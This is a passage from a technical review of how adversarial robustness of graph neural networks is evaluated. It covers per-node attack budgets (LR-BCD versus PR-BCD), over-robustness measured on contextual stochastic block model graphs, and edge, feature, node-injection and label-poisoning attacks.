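The correction to 798 weakens the argument about rewiring a little but doesn't remove it. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with PR-BCD, the attack that limits only the total, at budgets of 10% and 25% by their own formula. That is roughly 80 and 200 changes. Most of the nodes that the attack flipped had received more changes than they had neighbours. Studies of local attacks rarely allow much more than that for a single target, so a global test without further limits can hand the attacker a power that the same researchers would consider unreasonable in a local test. (Whether a node with an entirely new neighbourhood still belongs to its old class is a separate question, for a later section.)

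### LR-BCD: a limit for each node

Gosch and colleagues built LR-BCD to enforce both kinds of limit in one global attack. Each node $i$ has its own budget $\Delta_i^{(l)}$, and the perturbation has to satisfy

$$\sum_{i<j} P_{ij} \le \Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} \le \Delta_i^{(l)} \;\text{ for every node } i$$

where $P_{ij}$ is 1 if the attacker changes the edge between $i$ and $j$. The usual local budget is half the node's degree, rounded down. On ogbn-arxiv it is a quarter.

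LR-BCD extends PR-BCD. During the search, $P_{ij}$ can take any value between 0 and 1, so that gradients exist. In each round, the attack picks a random block of possible edges, moves their values in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects the result back into the allowed set. Finding the nearest allowed point is easy with only a total limit, but hard when every node has a limit as well, so LR-BCD uses a greedy rule. It goes through the candidate changes from highest value to lowest and accepts each one that fits within the total budget and the budgets of both its nodes. After the last round, the same rule picks the final set of discrete edge changes.

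In a small example of that final step, nodes a, b, c and d may each be changed once, and the candidates are a–b with value 0.9, a–c with 0.8 and c–d with 0.3. The attack accepts a–b, which uses up the budgets of a and b. It must then skip a–c, the second most promising change, and accept c–d. With only a total limit of two, it would have taken a–b and a–c. The local limits keep the attacker from concentrating on the best targets and spread the changes over the graph.

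The local limits also protect some nodes completely. Half of one neighbour rounds down to zero, so the attacker cannot change the edges of a node with a single link, even by connecting another node to it. Nodes with two or three neighbours can have one edge changed each. Most nodes in Cora-ML therefore have a local budget of zero or one. In the plain averaging example, where misclassifying a node takes two more changes than it has neighbours, no attack could succeed within these limits. A GCN's accuracy still dropped from 82.5% to 48.5% at a 25% budget, no doubt partly because real neighbours agree less than those in the example and because an attacker can also affect a node by changing its neighbours' edges.

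The table gives the percentage of Cora-ML test nodes that the GCN and the graph attention network (GAT), both trained normally, still classify correctly.

| Model and attack | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, total limit only (PR-BCD) | 66.2 | 57.4 | 38.0 |
| GCN, total and local limits (LR-BCD) | 66.0 | 59.2 | 48.5 |
| GAT, total limit only (PR-BCD) | 59.9 | 51.4 | 33.1 |
| GAT, total and local limits (LR-BCD) | 60.4 | 47.9 | 27.1 |

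For the GCN, local limits make no difference at 5% and add more than ten points at 25%, which makes sense because a small total budget leaves few edge changes to concentrate on one node. When Gosch and colleagues removed the local limits from LR-BCD, it did about as well as PR-BCD against self-trained models on Cora-ML, so the gap between the two attacks probably comes from the limits and not from the greedy rule.

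GAT shows the opposite, which indicates that PR-BCD was a weak attack on it. PR-BCD can choose any perturbation that LR-BCD can at the same total budget, so the best attack without local limits must do at least as much damage as any attack with them. Yet at the largest budget PR-BCD left GAT with 33.1% accuracy, while the more restricted LR-BCD left it with 27.1%. The lower figure is therefore a valid upper bound on GAT's worst-case accuracy in both settings, and PR-BCD missed perturbations that lower GAT's accuracy by at least six more points. The same reversal appears on Cora and Citeseer. Running a test both with and without local limits allows this check without further experiments.

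The choice of limits also affects the defence when the defender trains on attacked graphs. GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give to information from each distance, almost stopped using the edges when trained against PR-BCD but kept using them when trained against LR-BCD. On Citeseer at 25%, each version did better under the attack it had trained on, with 70.1% compared to 68.5% under LR-BCD and 64.3% compared to 60.9% under PR-BCD. These gaps are smaller than the standard errors, but a defender who trains against an attacker with unrealistically loose limits may end up with something close to an MLP.

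Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe the local limit slightly differently, as a ban on raising a node's degree by more than half. Taken literally, that would let the attacker replace all of a node's neighbours, because the degree would stay the same. LR-BCD would not allow this, because it counts each deletion and each insertion. A paper that reports a local limit should state which of the two it uses.

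### The degree-distribution test

Nettack, the attack in the 2018 study by Zügner and colleagues, restricts changes to the graph's degree distribution as well as the number of edges changed. The perturbation was meant to be hard to notice, and an observer might notice if the degrees no longer looked natural. In many real graphs the share of nodes with degree $k$ falls off roughly as a power law, $k^{-\alpha}$. Nettack tests whether the clean and perturbed degrees could plausibly come from the same power law, and rejects the perturbation if they could not.

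Mujkanovic and colleagues leave this test out because they regard it as a weak extra defence. The degree distribution is only one of many properties that can distinguish two graphs, and they see nothing special about it. It is a property of the whole graph, with no clear connection to the class of any single node. Zügner and Günnemann had also found that enforcing the test hardly weakened their poisoning attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues add that many other papers on node classification limit only the number of changed edges.

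The test does little to protect a single node, as a simple swap shows. Suppose the target is linked to a, and a node c of another class is linked to e. The attacker deletes both edges and links the target to c and a to e. Every node has as many neighbours as before, so no test based on degrees can detect the change. Two such swaps replace both neighbours of the +1 node in the averaging example and flip its sign. They require eight edge changes in total, four of them at the target. A local limit of half the target's degree would have allowed only one change there.

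Because the test barely weakens attacks, leaving it out should have little effect on comparisons with older results. The test would matter more if a real defender monitored the degree distribution, but that monitoring would then be part of the defence, and the evaluator should test it as such.

### Budgets in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use both fixed counts and percentages. Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2025) test global budgets from 1% to 15% on the smaller graphs, and between one and ten changes for a single target. In the single-target tests, a larger budget did not make up for a weak attack. With up to ten changes on Cora ML, PR-BCD failed to flip 16 nodes, while their own genetic search, EvA, failed on two. Ten changes were therefore enough to flip at least 14 of those 16 nodes, but PR-BCD did not find the right ones. With only one change, PR-BCD did better than EvA.

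In *RGDM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that generates artificial labelled nodes, links them to the attacked graph and trains on the result. They use the budgets now customary for poisoning. Metattack, a global attack, may change 5% to 25% of the edges, in steps of five percentage points, and Nettack may make one to five changes per target. The results described earlier from Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark were obtained with a single change per target.

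A defence that adds edges can lower the perturbation rate without removing any harmful edges. Citeseer has 3,668 edges in the version that Mujkanovic and colleagues use, so a 25% attack makes 917 changes. RGDM's artificial nodes add 785 edges, which brings the total to 4,453 and lowers the rate to about 20.6%. Wang and colleagues call this a denominator effect and claim no robustness from it. When they attack the enlarged graph with knowledge of the defence, they rightly keep the number of changed edges at its original level. Recomputing 25% on the enlarged graph would give the attacker about 196 extra changes.

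Their results for an undefended GCN also show how much the unit used for the budget can affect which data set looks fragile. Nettack with five changes per target lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 55.5% on Cora, but only from 97.0% to 93.0% on Polblogs, a network of political blogs with far more links per node. Under Metattack at 25% of the edges, accuracy fell to 47.5% on Cora and 49.2% on Polblogs, which is no better than chance on Polblogs because it has only two classes. The two attacks differ in more than their budgets, but the number of links per node probably explains much of the contrast. Five changes are few for a well-connected blog, while a quarter of all edges in a dense graph is a very large number. No single budget suits both graphs, which is one reason to report accuracy over a range of budgets, as a later section does for seven defences.

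## Checking that a perturbed node still has the same correct label

An adversarial example is supposed to change a model's prediction without changing the correct answer, which is hard to guarantee on a graph. In the global attacks on Cora-ML described above, most of the nodes whose predictions the attacker flipped had received more edge changes than they had neighbours. If a node's neighbours are good evidence of its class and the attacker outnumbers them with new ones, changing the prediction may be sensible. A benchmark that compares predictions with the original labels still counts the change as an error and rewards a model that keeps its old prediction.

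Researchers who work on images can check whether a label is still correct by looking at the altered picture. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered their class according to human labellers. The models were provably robust to these changes, so they kept their original answers, which were now wrong. Defences against ordinary attacks made models worse at handling such changes. Certificates therefore don't solve the problem, because a prediction that provably stays the same can still become wrong.

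Looking at a graph helps much less. Few people could tell from a Cora paper's word list and citations whether one more false citation changes its most plausible topic.

For some graph tasks, a program can recompute the right answer. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked networks that count small patterns in a graph, such as triangles. After each edge change, an exact algorithm updates the true count by examining only the area around that edge. The attack looks for graphs on which the network's count differs from the updated true count. They also ran attacks that had to leave the true count unchanged. On a scale of vulnerability from 0 to 1, one network scored 0.20 for triangles when the true count could change and 0 when it could not, so all its failures in that test came from not tracking changes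 in the true count.

No algorithm can compute the correct label when that label is the topic of a paper. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, therefore generated artificial graphs for which they could compute the best possible prediction before and after an attack.

### Graphs with a known best answer

Their generator, the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), builds a graph one node at a time. It first draws the class $y_i$ of the new node, 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then draws the node's features from a bell-shaped distribution around the mean of that class:

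$$X_i \mid y_i \sim \mathcal N\big((2y_i-1)\,\mu,\; \sigma^2 I\big)$$

Finally, it adds an edge to each earlier node with probability $p$ if the two classes match and $q$ if they don't. Gosch and colleagues used training graphs with 1,000 nodes and 21 features, and set $p = 0.63\%$ and $q = 0.15\%$. This gives a node about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora. They varied $K$, the distance between the two class means in units of $\sigma$. At $K = 0.1$ the features are almost useless for predicting a node's class, and at $K = 5$ they are enough on their own.

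Because the process is known, Bayes' rule gives the most likely class of a newly added node from its features, its edges and the classes of the other nodes. No classifier can be right more often than this Bayes classifier. If the two classes are equally large, it computes

$$\log\frac{P(y_v=1)}{P(y_v=0)} = \frac{2\mu^\top x_v}{\sigma^2} + w\,(n_1-n_0), \qquad w=\log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)} \approx 1.44$$

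where both probabilities are conditional on the data, $x_v$ are the node's features, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ count its neighbours in each class. The node belongs in class 1 if the sum is positive.

Take a node of class 1 with two neighbours, both of class 1, at $K = 1$. If its features are exactly average for its class, the first term is $K^2/2 = 0.5$. The sum is $0.5 + 2 \cdot 1.44 = 3.38$, which makes class 1 about 97% likely. Inserting a neighbour of class 0 or deleting a neighbour of class 1 lowers the sum by 1.44. After three insertions the sum is −0.94 and class 1 is only 28% likely, so class 0 is now the more likely label.

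The plain averaging model from the discussion of budgets changes its prediction for a node with two agreeing neighbours only after four insertions. An ordinary test with a budget of four would count this as a successful attack, even though the model's new prediction matches the best available one.

### Adversarial and over-robust examples

Gosch and colleagues define both kinds of example with a reference classifier $g$, which stands in for the correct answer. On the artificial graphs, $g$ is the Bayes classifier. Let $f$ be the model under attack, $G$ the clean graph and $\tilde G$ a perturbed graph within the budget. For a given node, $\tilde G$ is an adversarial example if

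$$f(G)=g(G), \qquad g(\tilde G)=g(G), \qquad f(\tilde G)\neq g(G)$$

and an over-robust example if

$$f(G)=g(G), \qquad g(\tilde G)\neq g(G), \qquad f(\tilde G)=g(G)$$

Both definitions require the model to be right on the clean graph. With two classes this leaves four cases:

| | Best answer stays the same | Best answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays the same | Correct | Over-robust example |
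| Prediction changes | Adversarial example | Correct |

An ordinary benchmark counts every unchanged prediction as correct and every changed prediction as wrong. By that standard, a model that puts every node in the same class is perfectly robust. It has no adversarial examples, because its predictions never change, but it is over-robust wherever its original prediction was right and the perturbation changes the best answer.

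To measure how common this is, Gosch and colleagues count how many changes a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree, and average over the test nodes. They call the result $R(f)$. A second figure, $R(f,g)$, includes only changes that leave the best answer as it was. The over-robust share of the measured robustness is

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

Suppose a node has four neighbours, the budget is four insertions, and the best answer changes at the third. A model that never changes its prediction withstands all four insertions, but it should have kept its prediction only for the first two. For this node $R(f) = 1$ and $R(f,g) = 0.5$, so half of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

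Removing over-robustness does not have to reduce accuracy. Gosch and colleagues prove that when the task is to classify one newly added node, the Bayes classifier minimises ordinary errors, adversarial examples and over-robust examples together. It makes the fewest ordinary errors by definition, and it has no adversarial or over-robust examples because both require a model to disagree with the Bayes classifier on the perturbed graph. However, a model can have neither kind of example and still be inaccurate. A model that always gives the opposite of the Bayes answer has none, because both kinds are counted only where the model is right on the clean graph. Robustness scores of this kind should therefore be reported with clean accuracy.

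### How few edges change the answer

The table gives the accuracy of the Bayes classifier and the percentage of test nodes whose most probable class changes when the attacker connects them to nodes of the other class.

| $K$ | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy, features and edges | 1 edge | 3 edges | As many as the degree | Degree plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
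| 1.0 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2.0 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3.0 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

At $K = 1.0$, inserting one edge changes the best answer for about one node in eleven, inserting three changes it for almost half, and inserting two more than the node's degree changes it for nearly all. Published attacks use these budgets. A model that kept all its correct predictions at the largest of them would differ from the best answer on almost every node.

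The percentages are high because these insertions are the most efficient way to change the best answer, and a real attack may choose less efficient ones. Nettack computes its changes on a simplified GCN, which is inaccurate when the features are poor and sometimes leads Nettack to add an edge to a node of the same class. At $K = 0.5$ and a budget of degree plus two, Nettack changed the best answer for 73.7% of nodes, while the most efficient insertions changed it for all of them. At $K = 1.0$, Nettack changed it for 90.1%.

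LR-BCD's per-node limits reduce the problem but don't remove it. In their later work on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues cite the CSBM results as a reason for these limits, which usually allow changes to half of a node's edges. Under the formula above, a node keeps its best answer within this limit if its neighbours all share its class and its features are average for that class. But if a node has two neighbours of each class, their effects cancel out and the best answer depends only on its features. If those features are average for its class and $K = 1$, inserting one edge is enough to change the best answer.

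### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues tested six standard GNNs and found over-robustness in all of them. They also tested label propagation (LP), alone and on top of a GNN. In the combined version, the GNN's predictions fill in for missing labels, and LP spreads them along the edges with the known labels. The table gives the over-robust share in per cent at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to each node's degree.

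| Attack | GCN | GCN with LP | LP | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$-weak | 30.3 | 20.9 | 13.7 | 35.6 |
| DICE | 29.2 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 35.0 |
| SGA | 16.9 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 36.4 |
| Nettack | 11.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 26.4 |
| GR-BCD | 7.6 | 1.9 | | |

The $\ell_2$-weak attack connects the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to the target's. DICE, as used here, picks nodes of the other class at random. SGA and Nettack use a surrogate model. GR-BCD uses the gradients of the attacked model, so it cannot be used on LP or the MLP.

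The over-robust share depends on both the attack and the model. A strong attack usually makes the GCN misclassify the node before the best answer changes, so little over-robustness is measured. A weak attack keeps adding edges without changing the GCN's prediction, so the model is counted as robust to changes that should have altered that prediction.

Label propagation (LP) reduces the share because it uses the known labels of a node's neighbours, whereas a GCN takes only their features as input. At $K = 0.5$, features are poor evidence of class, and $\ell_2$-weak picks neighbours from the other class whose features resemble those of the node's own class. The GCN's input then barely distinguishes them from neighbours in the node's own class. Clean accuracy shows the same gap, with 71.5% for the GCN, 86.1% for the GCN with LP, 89.2% for LP alone and 90.3% for the Bayes classifier. Some of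 the GCN's over-robustness therefore comes from not having the neighbours' labels. At $K = 3$ and above, where labels add less, LP lowered the GCN's accuracy by about one percentage point.

In these experiments, every node in the training graph had a known label or was removed before training. Standard benchmarks label few nodes, which makes the best classifier harder to compute. In *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023) derived an algorithm for CSBM graphs with partial labels and conjectured that it is optimal. They also found that GNNs can be considerably less accurate than this algorithm. The algorithm could serve as a reference classifier in a setting closer to standard benchmarks, although its optimality has not been proved.

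### When ignoring the edges wins

The MLP has the highest over-robust share under every attack that applies to it. At $K = 0.5$ it classifies 57.2% of nodes correctly, with or without an attack. It would overtake the GCN in an ordinary ranking once an attack had changed a fifth of the GCN's correct predictions, even if the GCN changed them because the best answer had changed. At degree plus two, the best answer changes for every node, so the MLP now disagrees with the Bayes classifier on every node where they had agreed before the attack.

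A published benchmark came close to rewarding a defence for discarding the graph's edges. Ngo and colleagues report that GNNGuard removed every edge on Chameleon, a graph whose linked nodes mostly belong to different classes. Its misclassification rate was 0.00% under all attacks, while RUNG, which they name as the best defence on such graphs, had rates of up to 2.3% in the evasion tests with one change. Ranked by misclassification rate alone, GNNGuard would come first. Ngo and colleagues call GNNGuard fragile on these graphs, but their score does not measure this fragility. They count an attack as successful if it flips a prediction that was correct beforehand, so low clean accuracy does not worsen a model's score. The protocol also does not check whether the original label is still the best answer after the attack.

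### Does it change the ranking?

Some over-robustness would be acceptable in a benchmark if all models had about the same amount. Gosch and colleagues therefore compared ordinary rankings with rankings by label-aware robustness, which they calculate by dividing $R(f,g)$ by the robustness of the Bayes classifier under the same attack.

The two rankings largely agreed under Nettack and GR-BCD. Under Nettack, models changed places only when their scores were very close. This is reassuring for existing benchmarks because it means a strong attack can rank models correctly without anyone knowing the true effect of each edge.

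Under DICE, the ordinary ranking was badly wrong, placing label propagation last by a wide margin at every feature separation. After correction for changes in the correct label, label propagation was the most robust model at $K = 0.5$ and below and remained competitive at $K = 1$. The ordinary score had penalised it for changing its predictions when the correct label had changed. The correction also changed the rankings under SGA, which is somewhat weaker than Nettack.

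This reassurance is limited, because an evaluator working on a real graph doesn't know whether an attack is strong enough, and some models resist every attack on edges simply by hardly using edges. Nettack is one of the strongest attacks in the study, yet even at $K = 2$, 19.2% of the MLP's robustness against it was over-robustness. As a defence comes closer to surviving every attack within a large budget, its over-robust share must approach the MLP's. Gosch and colleagues ranked ordinary GNNs and label propagation but none of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues studied, so they leave open what kind of robustness defences improve.

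### From artificial graphs to real ones

The Bayes classifier for a real citation graph is unknown, so Gosch and colleagues could look only for indirect evidence. On Cora-ML, they took test nodes that a GCN classified correctly and linked each to more and more nodes of one other class, starting with those whose features were most similar. Half of the nodes with a single neighbour kept their predicted class after more than ten insertions. In a version of the experiment with few labels, these nodes kept their predicted class through an average of more than 40 insertions on all four graphs tested, counting for each node only the class that took the most insertions to change the prediction.

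When every training node had a label, adding label propagation to the GCN greatly reduced these numbers and barely lowered accuracy (86.7% on Cora-ML, compared with 87.1% for the GCN alone). A GCN on CSBM graphs with $K = 1.5$, where over-robustness is certain, also withstood fewer insertions than one on Cora-ML. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most robust predictions on real graphs are over-robust.

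This is plausible but unproven, because it depends on how informative the features are. At $K = 5$, even a budget of degree plus two changed the best answer for only 9.1% of nodes. The words in a paper may identify its topic so clearly that ten unrelated citations should make no difference. GCNs' large lead over MLPs on Cora suggests that edges matter there, but those MLPs were trained on only 20 labels per class and might have learned much more from the words if they had had more labels.

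Another objection is that CSBM graphs lack the few highly connected nodes of many real networks. This seems less serious, because Gosch and colleagues found similar over-robustness when they repeated the experiments with a generator that produces such nodes. They also ran Nettack on these graphs with and without its degree-distribution test, and the over-robust share hardly changed.

"Correct" can mean a node's true class or its most likely class given the data, and an attack can change the second without changing the first. A paper about genetics is still about genetics after someone adds false citations to it, and a CSBM also draws each node's class before any edge exists. If the added edges are misleading but the node is unchanged, a defence that resists them gives the true answer, and calling this over-robustness seems harsh. In other cases the node itself changes. Gosch and colleagues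 give the example of an attacker who takes over a clean social media account and tries to stay undetected while using it maliciously. A model that still trusts the account because of its old features is wrong. An evaluator has to decide which of these cases the benchmark represents before counting an unchanged prediction as a success. Even when the node is unchanged, a model that disregards misleading edges will also disregard the same edges when they occur naturally, which lowers its accuracy on clean data.

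Later work has questioned the method's scope more than its results. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out that the analysis only covers artificial graphs with a known optimal classifier and is not straightforward to extend to real graphs. They ask instead whether a defender would notice the attack. Existing measures of noticeability compare statistics of the clean and perturbed graphs, such as degrees or the similarity of neighbours. On Cora, Jo and colleagues let an attack propose four times as many edges as it needed, then kept those that disturbed a given statistic least. This lowered the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect. None of the four measures they tested reached statistical significance until the attacker had added more than 10% of the original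 number of edges.

Their replacement, HideNSeek, trains a model to tell original edges from added ones and rates an attack by how well the model separates them. It is much harder to evade, but it doesn't measure whether a node's correct label has changed, because an edge can look entirely natural and still change the most likely class, or look conspicuous and leave the class unchanged.

*AHSG* (2024) proposes a new attack and also argues that a budget alone does not preserve a node's meaning. The attack limits how far the nodes' learned internal representations can move, to try to keep the graph's main content intact. This works on real graphs, but the check now relies on a learned representation, which is not guaranteed to track the correct class.

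Until someone finds a trustworthy reference for real graphs, an evaluator can test a new defence on CSBM graphs as well as on the usual citation data. The over-robust share can be computed on CSBM graphs, and a defence whose share is close to the MLP's probably gets much of its score by ignoring the edges.

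## Choosing the perturbation type: edges, features, new nodes, labels or text

The attacks discussed so far, like most in the literature, mainly add and delete edges. Many real attackers can't edit edges freely, but a fraudster can open new accounts, a spammer can rewrite a profile, and a hostile crowd worker can mislabel training data. A defence that resists one type of perturbation may fail against another. The MLP baseline is the clearest example, because edge changes never affect it but changes to features or training labels can.

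| Type | What the attacker changes | Who could do it | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Links between existing nodes | Someone who controls one end of a link | Number of edges, in total or per node |
| Features | The numbers that describe a node | The owner of a profile or document | Number of changed entries, or the largest change to any entry |
| New nodes | Extra nodes with their own features and links | Anyone who can register accounts | Number of nodes, links per node, range of feature values |
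| Labels | The classes of training nodes | A crowd worker or data supplier | Share of training labels |
| Text | The words behind the features | The author of the text | Number of edits, or similarity in meaning |

### Adding edges and deleting them

An added edge and a deleted edge usually count as one change each, but they have different effects. In the averaging example from the discussion of budgets, where a node and all its neighbours score +1, deletions alone can never flip the node, because it keeps its own score even if it loses every neighbour. Deletion can work when some neighbours already score −1. If the node has three neighbours that score +1 and two that score −1, deleting the edges to the three +1 neighbours brings the sum, including the node's own +1, to −1. Adding edges to three more −1 neighbours gives the same sum.

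*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* cites an earlier finding that insertion does the most harm. Ngo and colleagues got a similar result when they split their naive attack into a version that only adds edges and one that only deletes them. The first links the target to the best-connected node in a random sample. The second deletes the target's edge to the neighbour whose surroundings have the largest feature values. Both did better than random edge changes, and the version that only adds edges was stronger in many settings.

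Whether an attack inserts or deletes edges matters for defences that filter edges. Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard can remove an edge that the attacker inserted, but they can't restore one that the attacker deleted. An attack that can do both may use most of its budget on insertions, so withstanding it is only weak evidence that a defence can handle deletions. If the threat is someone hiding a link to an accomplice, the evaluator should run an attack that only deletes edges.

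### Changing features

For features that record which words occur in a paper, the budget counts changed entries. For continuous features it usually caps the change in any one entry. Ngo and colleagues define a single budget for features and edges:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{v} |X_{uv} - X'_{uv}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

Changing one word therefore counts as much as changing one edge. This equal weighting is arbitrary, because a new edge brings in all the features of another node, while a changed word alters one of the 1,433 entries in a node's feature vector on Cora.

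Averaging over neighbours exposes a model to edge attacks but gives it some protection when the attacker changes only the target's own features. In one GCN layer, these features have a weight of 1/3 if the target has two neighbours and 1/11 if it has ten, compared with 1 in an MLP. A defence that becomes robust to edge attacks by relying less on neighbours may therefore become more vulnerable to feature attacks.

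Ngo and colleagues ran feature variants of five attacks on four undefended models. The table gives the percentage of target nodes in Cora that a GCN misclassified in the evasion setting after one change.

| Attack | Edge version | Feature version |
|---|---|---|
| FGA | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 29.3 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 29.6 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 31.1 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 28.5 |

The rankings were also similar. Across all the feature tests, Nettack had the best average rank, 1.52, and FGA came second with 2.56. The attacks succeeded on 94.85% of low-degree targets but only 11.92% of high-degree ones. Ngo and colleagues concentrate on edges because they conclude that feature attacks largely mirror edge attacks.

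The two columns are suspiciously close, because one changed word is unlikely to do as much damage as one changed edge. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, describe edge poisoning as more effective than feature poisoning. The shared budget allows both kinds of change, and Ngo and colleagues' account of the feature variants doesn't rule out edge changes. If the variants still used most of their budget on edges, that alone would explain the similar results. A run with the edges frozen would show whether feature changes alone do as much damage. Even then, the results would cover only undefended models, so they can't show that a defence against edge attacks also resists feature attacks.

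### Injecting new nodes

Editing an existing graph is often too expensive for a real attacker, which is the main argument for studying node injection. The attacker adds nodes, chooses their features and links them to existing nodes. In matrix form,

$$X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{atk}} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & A_{\text{atk}} \\ A_{\text{atk}}^{\top} & O_{\text{atk}} \end{bmatrix}$$

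where $X_{\text{atk}}$ holds the new nodes' features, $A_{\text{atk}}$ their links to existing nodes and $O_{\text{atk}}$ the links among themselves. The budget limits the number of new nodes and the links of each, and keeps every feature value within the range found in the original data.

TDGIA, which Zou and colleagues published in 2021, is a well-known attack of this type. It first links the new nodes to existing nodes that are easy to influence, chiefly those with few neighbours. It then uses gradients to adjust the new nodes' features so that the model misclassifies as many targets as possible.

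*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* explains why injection attacks are strong and why they are easy to stop. Suppose an edge attack would link a target $u$ to a node $v$. An injection attacker can instead add a node $w$, link it to both, and choose its features so that the prediction for $u$ changes in the same way. The attacker can then adjust those features further to do more damage. For a GCN without non-linear steps, the paper proves that the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best edge attack, with an equal or smaller budget. However, this comparison counts one injected node as one change, even though $w$ also adds two edges.

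The extra adjustment also gives the attack away. With each gradient step, the features of $w$ become less similar to those of $u$, or at best stay equally similar. The paper measures the effect with a feature-based version of homophily:

$$h_u = \cos\Big(X_u,\; \sum_{j \in \mathcal N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\Big)$$

The measure $h_u$ compares a node's features with the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. Injection lowered $h_u$ far more than edge attacks did, often to values well outside the clean graph's range. A defence can then delete every edge between nodes whose features are too dissimilar. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, these deletions make injection no more harmful than the edge attack it imitates. One condition is that a node's features depend only on its class, which is unrealistic, since a model could then classify every node without using edges. The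 experiments are better evidence. With GNNGuard in place, injection did little or no damage, while edge attacks still changed some predictions.

A test with plain TDGIA would therefore make GNNGuard look almost immune to fake accounts, although a small change to the attack is enough to get past it. The paper adds a term to the attacker's objective that rewards similarity:

$$\max_{G'} \; \ell_{\text{attack}}(G') + \frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{w \in V_{\text{atk}}} h_w$$

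Here $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of injected nodes, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to blending in. The new nodes still push predictions towards the wrong class, but they resemble their neighbours closely enough to get past the filter. In tests with 38 defence models on six data sets, the modified attacks broke the similarity-based defences and clearly outperformed earlier injection attacks.

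The damage to homophily comes from optimising the injected nodes' features, not from adding nodes. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested injection on graphs from a fake-news data set, where the attacker could add only real users from other graphs, with their features unchanged. Homophily did not fall significantly even with a budget of 25%, and for most models a larger budget raised it. No attacked graph had lower homophily than the lowest found in the training graphs, so a simple threshold would not have caught the attack. An attacker who copies real profiles may therefore pass a similarity filter, but cannot optimise the features, which is what makes injection so strong.

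### Flipping training labels

Label poisoning changes the training labels but not the graph or the features, so a defence that cleans the graph has nothing to remove. The budget is a share $\epsilon$ of the training labels, which is very few in the usual benchmarks because labels are scarce. With 140 training labels on Cora-ML, for example, a 5% budget allows seven label changes.

Flipping even one label can substantially lower a GNN's accuracy. In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) tried every possible single-label flip on a tiny version of Cora-ML. The most damaging flip lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%.

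The workshop paper *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that earlier work had not measured the strength of label attacks properly, and listed five pitfalls. The full version of the paper lists six.

| Earlier tests | Correction | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Many more validation labels than training labels (500 and 140 on Cora-ML) | Equal numbers | Removes an unrealistic aid to the defender |
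| No standard deviation across splits | Mean and deviation over ten splits | Shows how much depends on the split |
| Only undefended models | Defended models as well | Some defences offer some protection |
| The same number of labels per class | Random sampling | Attacks become weaker, by up to 17% |
| Default hyperparameters | Tuning over 20 configurations | Attacks become weaker |
| Clean validation labels | The attacker can poison these too | Attacks become stronger |

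Using balanced classes and untuned models exaggerated the damage, while using clean validation labels understated it. With all the errors corrected, LAFAK, a leading attack, did about 9% less damage on Cora-ML on average across the models. The workshop version reports differences of up to 19.37% on the same data set.

*Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* claimed that its maximum gradient attack was the state of the art. Once Lingam and colleagues tuned the victim model, however, the attack was no better than flipping random labels at budgets of 5% and 15%. One possible reason is that it uses gradients to choose which nodes to relabel, but then gives each one the wrong class with the highest index number, and that numbering is arbitrary. A defence that survived this attack at those budgets would have shown only that it could cope with random label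 errors.

Random label errors are a much easier test for a defence than errors chosen by an attacker. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* distinguishes label noise, which is random, from label poisoning, in which the attacker picks the flips that do the most damage on the given data. RTGNN, a defence against noisy labels, reportedly recovered well with up to 40% of labels wrong when all the mislabelled nodes in a class received the same wrong label. Attacks by Lingam and colleagues severely damaged its performance by changing only 10% of labels.

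Their strongest attack replaces the GCN with a linear surrogate, whose trained weights follow from a formula, and then searches for the labels that do the most harm. The attack worked best when it could flip labels only between two classes, even though the unrestricted version can make all of those flips and many more. This is apparently because the unrestricted version fits the surrogate too closely. With 15% of labels poisoned, an untuned GCN had 59.1% accuracy under the unrestricted version and 65.5% under the two-class version. After the defender tuned the model, the two-class version did more harm. An evaluator should therefore run both versions and include random flips as a baseline.

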